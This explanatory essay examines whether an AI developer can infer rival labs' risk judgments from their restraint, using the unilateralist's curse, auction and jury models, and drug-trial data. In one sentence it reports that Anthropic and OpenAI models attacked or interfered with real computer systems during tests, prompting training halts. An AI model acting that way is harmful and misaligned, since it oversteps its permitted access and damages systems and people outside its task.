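# Inferring rival AI labs' risk judgments from their observed restraint

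## Why an AI developer might read its rivals' restraint

Suppose five companies could each take the same step with a powerful AI system, such as publicly releasing a model that is very good at breaking into computers. Four of them have not taken it. The fifth has run its own tests and believes the step is safe. The fact that nobody else has gone ahead may or may not be further evidence about the risk.

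The fifth company would most like to know each rival's private risk estimate, which is how dangerous that rival believes the step would be, whether or not it says so. Usually the company can observe only restraint, which is when a rival forgoes, delays or limits something that outsiders might have expected it to do with an AI system. The company has to infer the estimate from the restraint, and people who think about AI policy disagree about how far to rely on that inference.

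In December 2026 the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and several Chinese companies some way behind. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). So when one developer can take a step, others will often be able to take it soon.

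AI developers also watch one another. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the view was spreading among them by July 2026 that progress might have to slow but that no single lab could slow down alone. One proposed solution is a conditional pause, in which a lab stops training and starts again if the others do not follow. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving favors such plans, but his *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) points out that they require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing, which companies tend not to do. Some companies' safety policies refer to rivals' conduct too.

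### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the standard philosophical argument for worrying about being the only one willing to take a step. It concerns groups in which every member means well and any member can act alone. In such a group, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, so the group takes harmful steps too often.

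One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical cases closely resembles the example of the five labs. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb until the late 1970s, and each had decided not to reveal it. The magazine *The Progressive* then pieced the mechanism together and published it, because its staff believed secrecy was shielding nuclear policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether that was a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, made a mistake when he imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Plenty of other people could have done the same but had not.

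The model behind the argument is short. Take *N* actors and a step whose true value to the world is *V\**, the same whoever takes it. Nobody knows *V\**. Each actor forms an estimate equal to *V\** plus a random error, independent of everyone else's error, and goes ahead if the estimate comes out above zero. Now let the step be harmful, so that *V\** is negative. An actor gets it wrong only if its error is large enough to push the estimate over zero. If *F(x)* is the chance that an error is no larger than *x*, the probability of that mistake is

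*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V\**)

and the probability that at least one of the *N* actors makes it is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − *F*(−*V\**)^*N*.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate this risk for errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a step whose true value is −1. A single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does so is 29% with two actors and 40% with three. They put it past 50% with four, though the formula gives 49.9%, and it is 58% with five. In the opening example, if five labs each judge correctly about five times in six, at least one would still take a bad step more often than not.

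Underestimates matter much less, because one optimist is enough for the group to act. If the true value were +1, the group would miss out on a good step only if all five badly underestimated it at once, which by the same formula happens about once in 10,000 cases. When a project needs everyone's cooperation, however, a single pessimist can block it, and the group does too little.

The actors in the model care only about the common good, and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, so the curse does not depend on greed or a general bias towards optimism. An AI company with investors and customers is a different kind of actor. The endnotes to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) partly address this difference. A self-interested company can also make a bad decision by taking a step that benefits it but harms everyone else. A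 shared optimistic bias makes a mistaken decision to proceed more likely even with one actor, while a pessimistic bias can offset the curse until the group is large enough to include someone who proceeds anyway. The endnotes also mention that real actors tend to have overlapping information and may not know how many others are in the same position, either of which makes the calculation considerably more complicated.

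The curse is worse when nobody can undo the step. In AI, the clearest example is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that once users have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot withdraw access or monitor how people use the model. The problem is milder when a company runs a model on its own servers, because it can switch the model off, though harm can still occur before anyone notices it.

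Writers on AI races sometimes use "unilateralist's curse" in a different sense. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses it for the finding that an actor who fears catastrophe more will race harder, provided that it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. That finding is about the incentive to be first. The 2016 argument requires only that several people form separate opinions and that none can veto the others, so it applies even without a race.

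### Why the remedy calls for rivals' estimates

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that an actor in this position should reduce its likelihood of acting alone enough to cancel the group's excess tendency to act. Most of their methods for doing this require some knowledge of what the other actors think.

The most direct approach is for all the actors to pool their data and reasoning, which may resolve the disagreement, though well-informed people often still disagree. Actors who cannot communicate can each correct their own estimate for the pivotal case, in which every other actor has held back and one actor's choice settles the outcome. To do this, they must guess how many others there are and how good their information is. An actor can also keep its own opinion but follow a majority vote of those able to take the step. If no vote is possible, it can choose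 to act only if it thinks a majority would have voted in favor. This rule works only as well as the actor's guess about the others, but even poor guesses help somewhat if the most optimistic actors realize that they are the most optimistic.

A few rules don't require such knowledge. The group could let its tallest member decide, which works surprisingly well in the model, but nobody would accept it. The group could also defer to existing law. But national laws apply only within a country's borders, and the country with the most favorable view of the step is the most likely to allow it.

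Scientists have sometimes pooled their views about a risk. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together, and the moratorium lasted until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975. In 1939, by contrast, the physicist Joseph Rotblat saw that uranium fission could set off an explosive chain reaction, correctly assumed that other scientists were close to the same result, and at first resolved to tell no one. Others plausibly resolved to do the same for the same reasons. If so, each of them had no way to learn that the others were also holding back.

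AI companies are somewhere between those two cases. They publish a lot about safety but seldom say how dangerous they think a given step is. Competition law is one obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from sharing safety information or testing jointly, even when the collaboration is demonstrably beneficial. Similarly, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and wants government support for them. A full explanation of why a model is dangerous can also be dangerous if it amounts to instructions.

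A developer's disclosures are also selective. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The August 2026 risk report that Amodei's essay links to is redacted.

Company leaders do give opinions about risk in public. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several, including Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe for civilization as a whole. But these opinions are about AI in general, so they give little help to a competitor deciding whether to release a particular model next month. Someone who holds Amodei's estimate could consider that release either harmless or reckless.

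### The forms that restraint takes

A company can hold back at any stage from the first training run to the finished product, and outsiders see some stages much better than others.

An AI developer can show restraint by delaying or pausing training. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purpose was to gain time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Earlier that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI had halted some training after their models attacked or interfered with real computer systems during tests. OpenAI's halt lasted two weeks and Anthropic's lasted several, according to *Anthropic pauses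 some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

A developer can train a model and then limit its own use of it for writing code or doing research before release. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making future models more capable. The wait is an experiment, and Lotz reports that Amodei presents it as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds better AI. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was waiting unless it told them.

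Restraint is most visible at release. A company can withhold a model from everyone outside, or it can limit the release to selected users, with or without a general release later. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a limited release in 2026. In November it went further and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

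A developer can also withhold capabilities in a general release. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a public version of Mythos called Claude Fable 5, which added safeguards to the same underlying model. Requests that touched on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training a smaller model on a stronger one's answers to copy its abilities) went to a weaker model. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* notes that the first version notified users of the switch in every case except distillation. Users whose requests touched on distillation would therefore not have known that Anthropic was withholding anything.

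Companies can also sell a model in one region while withholding it, or one of its features, from another. A lab may offer a model as a paid service for years without releasing its weights, or may choose not to publish the research method that produced it.

### Five explanations for restraint

In the model, an actor holds back only because its estimate is negative. Companies also hold back for reasons that don't depend on their estimate of danger. These reasons count as "other motives," and they include four of the five explanations below.

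1. Danger. The company thinks that the step is too risky, because people might misuse the model or because the model might act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind for its six-week training delay, while denying that any incident had prompted it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the company would stop entirely if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely.

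2. Law. A statute or a government stands in the way, or the company expects one to. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in June, the policy writer Dean Ball complained of a situation in which the US government decides which companies may have frontier models.

3. Business. Waiting can pay. In the economic model of Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, firms may delay a launch in order to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost to themselves, which is the strategy of a fast follower: let others go first, then copy what worked. The same model can also produce the opposite, a rush to deploy too early when being first brings an advantage. Delay has a price, too. Ball's point in the passage that Willison quoted was that labs earn back a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up.

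4. Reputation. Customers, employees, investors or regulators may think better of a company that looks careful. Anthropic announced its November pause while facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported. Its shares rose 15.9% that day.

5. Inability. The company has nothing ready, or lacks the computing power to offer it widely. When StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted the news of the training delay to the forum LessWrong, one reader asked how anybody could tell it from an ordinary gap between training runs. Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of their training anyway.

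Several of these explanations can hold at once, even for a single release. Claude Fable 5 routed requests on four topics to a weaker model. Three of them, biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, are areas where a user could do serious harm. The fourth, distillation, is also how a competitor would copy the product.

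## The view that rivals' restraint is evidence of danger

The case for treating a rival's restraint as evidence of danger comes mostly from auction theory. Economists noticed that the highest bidder at an auction has often overestimated the item's value, and that a careful bidder can allow for this before seeing anyone else's bid. Bostrom and colleagues applied the same reasoning to situations in which each of several actors can act alone. How strongly this reasoning applies depends on what the rivals think, including about each other.

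### The winner's curse

In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows its value beforehand. Suppose six oil companies survey the same stretch of seabed, and each estimates what the oil there is worth. Their estimates may be right on average, but the company with the highest estimate will tend to bid the most, so it wins mainly when it has overestimated, and pays too much. This is called the winner's curse, and it gets worse with more bidders because the highest of many estimates is usually further above the true value than the highest of a few.

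The economist Robert Wilson's theory of common-value auctions explains, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022), why rational bidders tend to bid below their own best estimate of a good's value, which economists call bid shading. As Bostrom and colleagues describe it, a bidder works out what the good would be worth if the bidder won, meaning everyone else had valued it less, and bids that lower figure. The bidder doesn't need to see any rival's bid to do this. Its own bid matters only if it wins, so it may as well assume it will win when choosing how much to offer.

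A developer that is alone in wanting to release a model is like the highest bidder in an auction. Even if it wants what is best for everyone rather than a profit, its estimate of the release's value is the most optimistic in the group and so is probably too high.

### Estimating a step's value in the pivotal case

Bostrom and colleagues call their version of bid shading the "meta-rationality model". An actor's choice matters only if no other actor will take the step, so it should estimate the step's value assuming that it is the most optimistic actor and that everyone else has judged against the step.

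The 2013 version of the paper writes this as an application of Bayes' rule. If "win" stands for being the actor whose choice decides the matter, then

*P*(*V\** | win) = *P*(win | *V\**) × *P*(*V\**) / *P*(win).

In words, a possible true value *V\** becomes more credible if it would have made this actor's lone optimism likely, and less credible if it would have made it unlikely. In the simplest case, all *N* actors start with the same beliefs and make independent errors. Let *v* be the actor's own estimate, *f* the probability density of an error, and *F*, as before, the chance that an error is no larger than a given size. The formula then becomes

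*P*(*V\** | *v*, win) = *K* × *P*(*V\**) × *f*(*v* − *V\**) × *F*(*v* − *V\**)^(*N*−1),

where *K* only makes the probabilities add up to one. The last term is the chance that all the other actors came out lower. It shrinks quickly as *V\** rises, because if the step were really good, at least one rival would probably have rated it highly too.

Bostrom and colleagues average the last two terms over every estimate that the deciding actor might have had. That average is 1/*N* whatever the true value is, so an actor learns nothing about the true value merely from being the most optimistic of *N*. Knowing that nobody's estimate was higher is informative when the actor also takes its own estimate into account.

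The correction can be large. Suppose the true values of steps like this one follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in estimating them follow the same distribution. An actor that estimates the value at +1 and ignores everyone else should expect a true value of +0.5, since half of the apparent benefit is probably error. If four rivals would each have gone ahead on any estimate above zero and none did, the expected value falls to about −0.5.

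An actor could also apply a fixed rule, going ahead only if its estimate exceeds some threshold *T*. Bostrom and colleagues look for the threshold that gives the best expected result when every actor uses it, which is the *T* that maximizes

∫ *V* × *P*(*V*) × [1 − (1 − *F*(*V* − *T*))^*N*] d*V*.

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one actor goes ahead when the true value is *V*. The best threshold is zero for a single actor, 0.54 for two actors, and 1 for four, which is one standard deviation of the error. An actor whose estimate is right at the threshold, and who assumes that all the others' estimates fell below it, expects the step to be worth zero.

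The rule prevents most of the harm in the example from the previous section. When four actors go ahead on any positive estimate, they take a step worth −1 about half the time. With a threshold of 1, they take it about 9% of the time. But they also miss a step worth +1 about 6% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% before.

### Five labs and a yes-or-no question

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simpler model in which a step is either good or bad. Its mathematics comes from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), a study of juries that must be unanimous to convict. A single juror can block a conviction, so a juror's vote matters only if all the others have voted guilty. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007), Feddersen explains that a strategic juror might therefore vote to convict despite personally believing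 the defendant innocent, because the others, if they all voted guilty, may have had information the juror lacks. An AI company that releases a model after all its rivals have declined is like the one juror who votes to acquit.

We will assume that the five labs from the opening example all want the same outcome and that the step is as likely to be good as bad. Each lab has private evidence that is right 75% of the time and is independent of the other labs' evidence. For now, we will also assume that each lab takes the step if its evidence is favorable and holds back if not.

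One lab's own evidence makes it 75% confident that the step is good, so the odds of danger are 1 to 3. The lab then considers its four rivals, all of which have held back. A rival holds back 75% of the time if the step is bad and 25% of the time if it is good, so each rival's restraint has a likelihood ratio of 3. Together, the four multiply the odds of danger by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The odds rise to 27 to 1, and the lab's confidence that the step is good drops from 75% to about 4%.

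The general formula for the lab's confidence, when all *N* − 1 rivals have held back and each actor's evidence is right with probability *p*, is

1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(*N*−2)).

The exponent is *N* − 2 because the lab's own favorable evidence cancels one rival's unfavorable evidence. With three or more actors, the result is always below 50%.

Even a lab that initially expects such steps to be safe should become much less confident when its rivals hold back. If 95% of comparable steps are good, favorable evidence raises the lab's confidence to 98%, but the restraint of four rivals then lowers it to 41%.

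A lab might still go ahead with so little confidence if it had much more to gain than to lose. The post gives an example with three actors, evidence that is right 60% of the time, and a benefit so large that a 10% chance of success justifies acting. The lone optimist's confidence is 40% by the formula and 23% according to the post, both well above 10%. So a lab could accept that its rivals' restraint is evidence of danger and still reasonably take the step.

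### When the rivals are deferring too

The calculation for the five labs assumes that each rival acts only on its own evidence. But a rival could go through the same reasoning. It might have favorable evidence, notice that nobody else has moved, conclude that the others must know something, and hold back. Its restraint would then show only that it had deferred to the others. If every lab does this, nobody's restraint is informative, and each lab should go back to trusting its own evidence. But once they all do that, restraint becomes informative again, and each lab again has a reason to defer to the others.

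Game theorists resolve the regress by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no actor would gain by changing only its own. The naive rule is not an equilibrium, because if everyone else followed it, a lab with favorable evidence would do better to hold back. The game has several equilibria. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* works out one in which all the actors use the same strategy, never acting on unfavorable evidence and acting on favorable evidence only some of the time, at random.

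Call that probability *r*. If the step is bad, a rival has favorable evidence 25% of the time, so it holds back with probability 1 − 0.25*r*. If the step is good, it holds back with probability 1 − 0.75*r*. The likelihood ratio of one rival's restraint is therefore

(1 − 0.25*r*) / (1 − 0.75*r*).

An actor will randomize only if acting and holding back look equally good to it. When the two possible mistakes are equally bad, this happens when the odds of danger are even. The actor's own favorable evidence has divided those odds by 3, so the restraint of all its rivals together must multiply them by 3. With 15 actors, the restraint of each of the 14 rivals must have a likelihood ratio equal to the fourteenth root of 3, about 1.08. Solving for *r*, the probability that an actor with favorable evidence acts, gives roughly 15%, the figure in the post. Such an actor holds back about 85% of the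 time, which is why one actor's restraint is only weak evidence of danger.

In this equilibrium, the rivals' restraint has a combined effect of a factor of 3, however many rivals there are. Restraint by forty rivals is no stronger evidence of danger than restraint by four, because each rival defers more when the group is larger.

For the five labs, *r* is 43%. The table shows how the lone optimist's confidence depends on how often its rivals would have acted on favorable evidence.

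| How often a rival with favorable evidence acts | Likelihood ratio of one rival's restraint | Optimist's confidence that the step is good after four rivals hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Always (naive) | 3 | 4% |
| 70% of the time | 1.74 | 25% |
| 43% of the time (equilibrium) | 1.32 | 50% |
| Never | 1 | 75% |

A lab that wants to treat its rivals' restraint as evidence of danger has to guess how they reason as well as what they know. That evidence is strongest when the rivals would have gone ahead if their own tests had looked good.

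The equilibrium is also an awkward guide to action. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that the best strategy identical actors can share is always an equilibrium. But if that strategy involves randomizing, any one actor can change its probabilities without changing the expected outcome. A lab that should act 15% of the time could act every time and do no expected harm if the other 14 kept to the strategy. If all 15 did this, the unilateralist's curse would return.

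Some other equilibria involve no randomizing. One is the rule that the tallest member decides, since nobody can improve the result by deviating from it. The shorter members' restraint is then uninformative, because they would have held back whatever their evidence was.

Rational actors still make many mistakes. If 15 naive actors face a bad step, at least one takes it 99% of the time. With 15 rational actors in equilibrium, this falls to about 43%, but the group also misses a good step about 18% of the time. A single actor would be wrong 25% of the time whether the step was good or bad, so the group does slightly worse on average than any one member would alone. If the same 15 decided by majority vote, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

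### Whether real bidders and juries reason this way

The best evidence that companies can reason about the pivotal case comes from auctions of oil leases. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, studied US government auctions of offshore drilling leases between 1954 and 1970. The companies could survey the seabed but not drill exploratory wells before bidding. Because later drilling revealed what was there, Hendricks and colleagues could compare the bids on 1,260 tracts with the tracts' actual value.

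They measured the winner's curse as the gap between the average value of all tracts on which a company bid a given amount and the average value of those it won with that bid. Averaged over all bids, the gap was $2.73 million (in 1982 dollars) on tracts with up to six potential large bidders and $6.13 million on tracts with more. Most of the large companies seem to have allowed for the curse. On the more competitive tracts, they bid about a third of what a tract was worth on average when they won it, and their profits were about the same as on the less competitive ones. The data were inconsistent with a model in which companies ignore what winning implies about a tract's value. But companies overbid on the less competitive tracts because they overestimated what those tracts were worth.

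The oil companies had advantages AI developers lack. The large ones bid on well over a hundred tracts each, and they learned from drilling how accurate their estimates had been. An AI company makes only a few major release decisions a year, and if it withholds a model, it may never find out what a release would have done. The oil companies also knew rivals were watching. They employed scouts to monitor one another's surveys, and often paid to survey tracts they had already rejected so that competitors couldn't tell which ones they wanted.

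Juries are a closer match, because one member can settle the outcome. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave each member of three- or six-person mock juries private information about the defendant's guilt. When a conviction had to be unanimous, a large fraction of jurors voted to convict even though their own information pointed towards innocence. These votes correspond to a lab holding back despite favorable evidence, and they were roughly as common as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts.

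The verdicts fit the theory less well. It predicts that juries will convict more innocent people under a unanimity rule than under majority rule, but Guarnaschelli and colleagues found the opposite. To explain both the votes and the verdicts, they needed a model that allows for jurors' errors. Under a unanimity rule, a single juror who doesn't follow the strategic reasoning can prevent a conviction, just as a single lab that doesn't follow it can release a model that all the others are withholding.

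Participants in laboratory experiments usually know how reliable the evidence is, whereas AI companies don't know how good their rivals' tests are. But Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, left the reliability unspecified and found that people could still vote strategically. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries than earlier experiments, also found strategic voting, though generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict. If AI companies behave like these jurors, they belong in the middle rows of the table, and their restraint is stronger evidence of danger than the equilibrium implies but weaker than it would be if they were naive.

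Feddersen told Kellogg Insight that the theory was "not a claim about how people actually reason" and that it leaves out deliberation. If jurors talk before they vote, their information is no longer private.

### Doubts about using the argument in practice

Bostrom and colleagues think their meta-rationality model might typically be infeasible to use. Humans only approximate ideal reasoners and can't do this much calculation, and the value of a real action is rarely a single number that two actors could compare. Bostrom and colleagues also worry about the assumption that everyone starts with the same beliefs. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* responds that dropping this assumption would not quite justify the naive rule, especially if each actor's evidence is good.

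Another objection is that much historical progress came from people who did what most of their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most others with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. If Ellsberg had treated their restraint as evidence, he would probably have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones. They also suggest that Ellsberg could have considered people without security clearances, many of whom would have wanted the papers published. But they accept that if a group is already biased against acting alone, their principle would make the bias worse.

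Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the argument but thinks society often makes it unnecessary. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for further testing, even if competitors might have dropped it, because the later stages of drug development exist to catch such problems. Entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, and most of those ideas are, but the economy benefits from the attempts.

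Armstrong would apply the argument where such protections are missing: to new technologies, areas with little regulation, and small chances of extreme harm. In the last case there is hardly any data, so actors have to rely on their own models, their estimates vary more, and the most optimistic one is likely to be further from the truth. Armstrong gives AI as an example that meets all three conditions, though in 2016 he meant future systems and explicitly excluded those that existed then. He also thought that large technology companies had more reason to worry than small ones, because they can reach many people with a product before any regulator reacts.

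### What the argument assumes

The calculation for the five labs depends on four assumptions, and the lone optimist's confidence rises quickly when any of them fails.

A rival's restraint is evidence of danger only if the rival could have taken the step. A company with no comparable model holds back whether the step is good or bad, so its restraint has a likelihood ratio of 1. If only two of the four rivals could have acted, the optimist's confidence falls to 25% instead of 4%. Bostrom and colleagues point out, however, that an actor may be unable to take a step because it judged the step too dangerous long ago and stopped developing the capability.

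The rivals' evidence must be independent. If all four relied on one outside evaluator's test, their restraint would count as only one piece of evidence, and the optimist's confidence would fall only to 50%. Sharing data doesn't always make rivals' judgments this dependent. In the oil auctions that Hendricks and colleagues studied, about six companies would typically split the cost of a seismic survey, and they still reached very different conclusions about where to drill.

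Treating a rival's restraint as evidence of danger also assumes that both companies are judging the same risk. AI companies have different models and safeguards, so a step can be safe for one and dangerous for another. A company that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, like the actor in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, could believe that the rival was right to hold back and that its own release would be safe. The rival's restraint would then be evidence about the rival's safeguards, and only indirectly about other companies'.

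Finally, all the actors must want the same thing and weigh possible mistakes the same way. A company that requires near certainty before it acts will often hold back despite favorable evidence, and a company with another motive for waiting, such as profit, might have held back from even a safe step.

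## The view that restraint usually has other causes

Sceptics think companies hold back mostly for other reasons, such as law, profit or reputation. If so, a company's restraint is only weak evidence of its private risk estimate.

Critics of the unilateralist's curse made this argument before anyone applied it to AI releases. *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, a post on LessWrong, lists things that discourage people from acting alone: conformity, loyalty to friends, fear of punishment or lost funding, and above all the difficulty of working out a better way to do something. These can stop good actions as easily as bad ones. One commenter argues that most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had been involved in what the papers revealed, so they had reason to keep quiet whatever they thought of the public interest. *Digital minds advocacy and the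 unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign for AI welfare, counts shared goals among the conditions for the curse and warns that remedies for the curse "do not robustly follow" without them.

AI companies have many motives for restraint besides concern about risk. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal and 20% expected a public release. The researchers named pressures to release, including the need to earn money and a culture of boasting, but an internal model could speed up the company's own research. One participant added that a large model may be uneconomical to sell and that competitors could copy it through distillation, so the company would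 sell smaller models distilled from it. These are forecasts, but a company that behaved this way would be withholding its best model for reasons unrelated to danger.

Some people suspect that the restraint is a form of advertising. The journalist Liu Xiaojie (2026) reports in *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* ("Too powerful to release?") that part of the public hears AI companies' repeated warnings about their own models as self-praise.

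### The five labs with other motives

The example of the five labs can include these motives. As before, each lab has private evidence that is right with probability *p* = 75%, and the fifth lab's evidence is favorable. Now let *r* be the probability that a rival has another motive strong enough to hold it back whatever its evidence. A rival without such a motive takes the step if its evidence is favorable and holds back if not. The likelihood ratio of one rival's restraint is then

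[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] / [*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)].

If each rival's motives are independent of the others', the four ratios multiply.

| Chance that another motive holds a rival back (*r*) | Likelihood ratio of one rival's restraint | Optimist's confidence that the step is good after four rivals hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 44% |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 66% |
| 1 | 1 | 75% |

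If other motives would stop each rival half the time (*r* = 0.5), the optimist is no longer nearly certain that the step is bad and thinks the odds are close to even. If they would stop each rival 80% of the time (*r* = 0.8), the optimist can mostly trust its own tests.

Mathematically, other motives have the same effect as deference. If a rival has another motive for restraint half the time, its restraint is as uninformative as if it ignored its own favorable evidence half the time. The two effects compound. Suppose that other motives stop each rival half the time, and that a rival without them acts on favorable evidence only 70% of the time because it too is wondering what the others know. The optimist's confidence would then be 56%.

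### How often danger is the reason in drug trials

Nobody has measured *r* for AI companies. Clinical trials offer a rough comparison, because sponsors who stop one early usually record why. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* used software to classify why 28,561 trials in the registry ClinicalTrials.gov had stopped. Only 3.38% had stopped because of safety or side effects, while 36.67% had stopped because too few patients enrolled. *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* covers 367 trials at German and Californian university hospitals, of which 4% ended because of evidence of harm and 66% for reasons unrelated to science. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* found that commercial or strategic decisions were the most common reason among 312 discontinued drug trials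 in China, at 26.9%.

If danger were the deciding reason in only 4% of cases where AI companies show restraint, *r* would be about 0.92, assuming that rivals' evidence is unfavorable half the time. The restraint of all four rivals would then lower the optimist's confidence only from 75% to 72%.

The comparison probably exaggerates the sceptics' case. Sponsors choose what to report, and in the German and Californian sample 10% gave no reason. Laboratory and animal tests also remove many dangerous drugs before a trial begins. Safety accounted for a larger share of stopped trials in phase I, when researchers first test a drug in people, than in later phases, and a new kind of AI model may be more like a phase I drug. AI companies also don't have to find patients, the main obstacle in two of the three studies.

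### One cause that holds back every rival

The table assumes that each rival has its own separate reasons. A single cause that affects all of them does far more damage to the inference. Suppose there is a 20% chance that something, such as a government order that doesn't bind the fifth lab, held back all four rivals at once, and that otherwise each followed its own evidence. The likelihood ratio of their combined restraint is

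[0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75^4] / [0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25^4] = 2.2,

compared with 81 if there were no such cause. The optimist's confidence rises from 4% to about 57%. If each rival had instead had its own, separate 20% chance of being stopped, the confidence would have been only 16%.

The difference arises because four independent labs would rarely all be wrong about a good step. If each lab's evidence is right 75% of the time, this happens about once in 256 cases. When no lab has taken a good step, any common cause more likely than that is a better explanation than four separate mistakes. Even a 5% chance of such a cause raises the optimist's confidence to about 31%.

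A common cause can also make unanimity less informative as the group grows. With ten rivals and the same 20% chance of a common cause, the optimist's confidence would be 71%. Even if the step were bad, all ten labs would get unfavorable evidence only about 6% of the time, so if all ten hold back, the common cause is probably responsible.

A commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* describes a related technique from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which is to become more confident in a conclusion when forecasters who don't usually agree all reach it. By the same logic, restraint by an American company that sells access to its models and a Chinese company that gives its weights away would be better evidence than restraint by two American companies with the same investors and regulators.

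### Learning from others when their preferences are unknown

So far the optimist has known how likely its rivals are to have other motives, but not which rivals have them. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, study what people can learn from a long series of other people's choices when those people want different things. In their model, people choose one after another. Each has some private evidence and sees all the earlier choices, but not what the earlier people knew or wanted.

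Some people in the model always make the same choice regardless of their evidence, like a company with an overriding commercial motive. They slow learning but don't necessarily prevent it. The group eventually reaches the right answer if everyone else has the same preferences and some of them have very strong evidence. But that takes many observations. At *r* = 0.8, about 40 rivals would have to hold back to provide as much evidence as four rivals with no other motives, and there are far fewer than 40 leading AI developers.

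Learning can fail completely when people have opposed preferences. In an example from Smith and Sørensen, drivers in Texas choose between a high road and a low road. Seventy percent are going to Houston and the rest to Dallas. Either the high road is better for Houston and the low road for Dallas, or the reverse, and nobody is sure which. If everyone knew, 70% of the traffic would take the high road in the first case and 30% in the second, and a newcomer could work out the answer by watching the cars. But while drivers are unsure, their shared belief can reach a point where the high road carries the same share of traffic in both cases. Watching the cars is then useless, so each new driver relies on private evidence alone and the shared belief never moves again. Smith and Sørensen call this "confounded learning" and show that beliefs that start near such a point can settle there.

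Confounded learning requires some actors to do the opposite of what others would do with the same belief. In AI, that would mean a company becoming more willing to take a step as it became more worried about it. Most other motives for restraint don't create this problem, because they make a company hold back from safe and dangerous steps alike.

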